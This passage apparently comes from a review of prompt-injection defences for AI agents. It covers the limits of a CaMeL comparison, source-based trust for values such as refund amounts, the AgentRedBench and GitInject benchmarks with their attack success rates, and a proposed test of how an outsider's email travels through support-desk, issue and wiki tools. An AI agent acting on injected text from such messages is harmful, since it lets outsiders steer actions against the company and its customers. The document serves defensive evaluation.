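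The whole comparison has several limits. The researchers adapted CaMeL to their own test environment, and they did not test FIDES. They ran each attack once, and the attackers could not adjust their text to a particular defence. Each attack was paired with a task that was certain to involve reading the attacker's text, so 17.0% does not estimate how often a random malicious message would succeed.

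Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent should accept each important value only from a source entitled to set it. This requires more than the two labels "trusted" and "untrusted". For example, a customer's email to a support desk should be accepted as a description of the problem, but it should not determine the size of the refund. A policy could express this if the label named the writer and the company had decided who may set each field. Free text would remain difficult, because a reply can contain many claims that may each have a different proper source.

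### The missing test on real business software

No published benchmark appears to run real support-desk, issue-tracking, mail and wiki software together and follow an outsider's message through all of it. The closest is *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), which covers 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. It has 215 main scenarios and another 50 chained scenarios, in which text from one service influences what the agent does in another.

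The services are simulations with the same tool descriptions as the real products. A language model writes a new attack for each run and can revise it up to five times. Eight models were tested without added protection, and the share of scenarios in which attacks fully or partly succeeded ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Dingeto and Leeney had first filtered the scenarios with another model, Claude Haiku, so they treat these figures as upper limits. The figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the danger to a company.

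The benchmark also starts after the step that causes trouble between Zendesk and Jira. The test program places the attacker's text directly in the simulated service that the agent will read, so the benchmark can't show whether a real integration would have kept the customer's name or an untrusted label when it copied the text. The researchers work for StackOne Technologies and use the benchmark to evaluate their own filter, which cut attack success by 75 to 77 percentage points on three models. They compare it with other filters, not with FIDES or CaMeL.

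*GitInject* (2026) uses real software to test agents that run in GitHub's automated jobs, as Cline's did. It confirmed 15 of the 23 attack scenarios it attempted. This is good evidence about GitHub alone, and the tests don't cover text copied from one company's product to another's.

A fuller test would start with an ordinary email to a support desk and let the standard integrations create the ticket, the issue and any wiki page. It would send both harmless and malicious messages along this path under each of the four approaches. It would record whether the author's identity and the labels survived each copy, then check whether the attacker gained anything and whether the customer's problem was solved.
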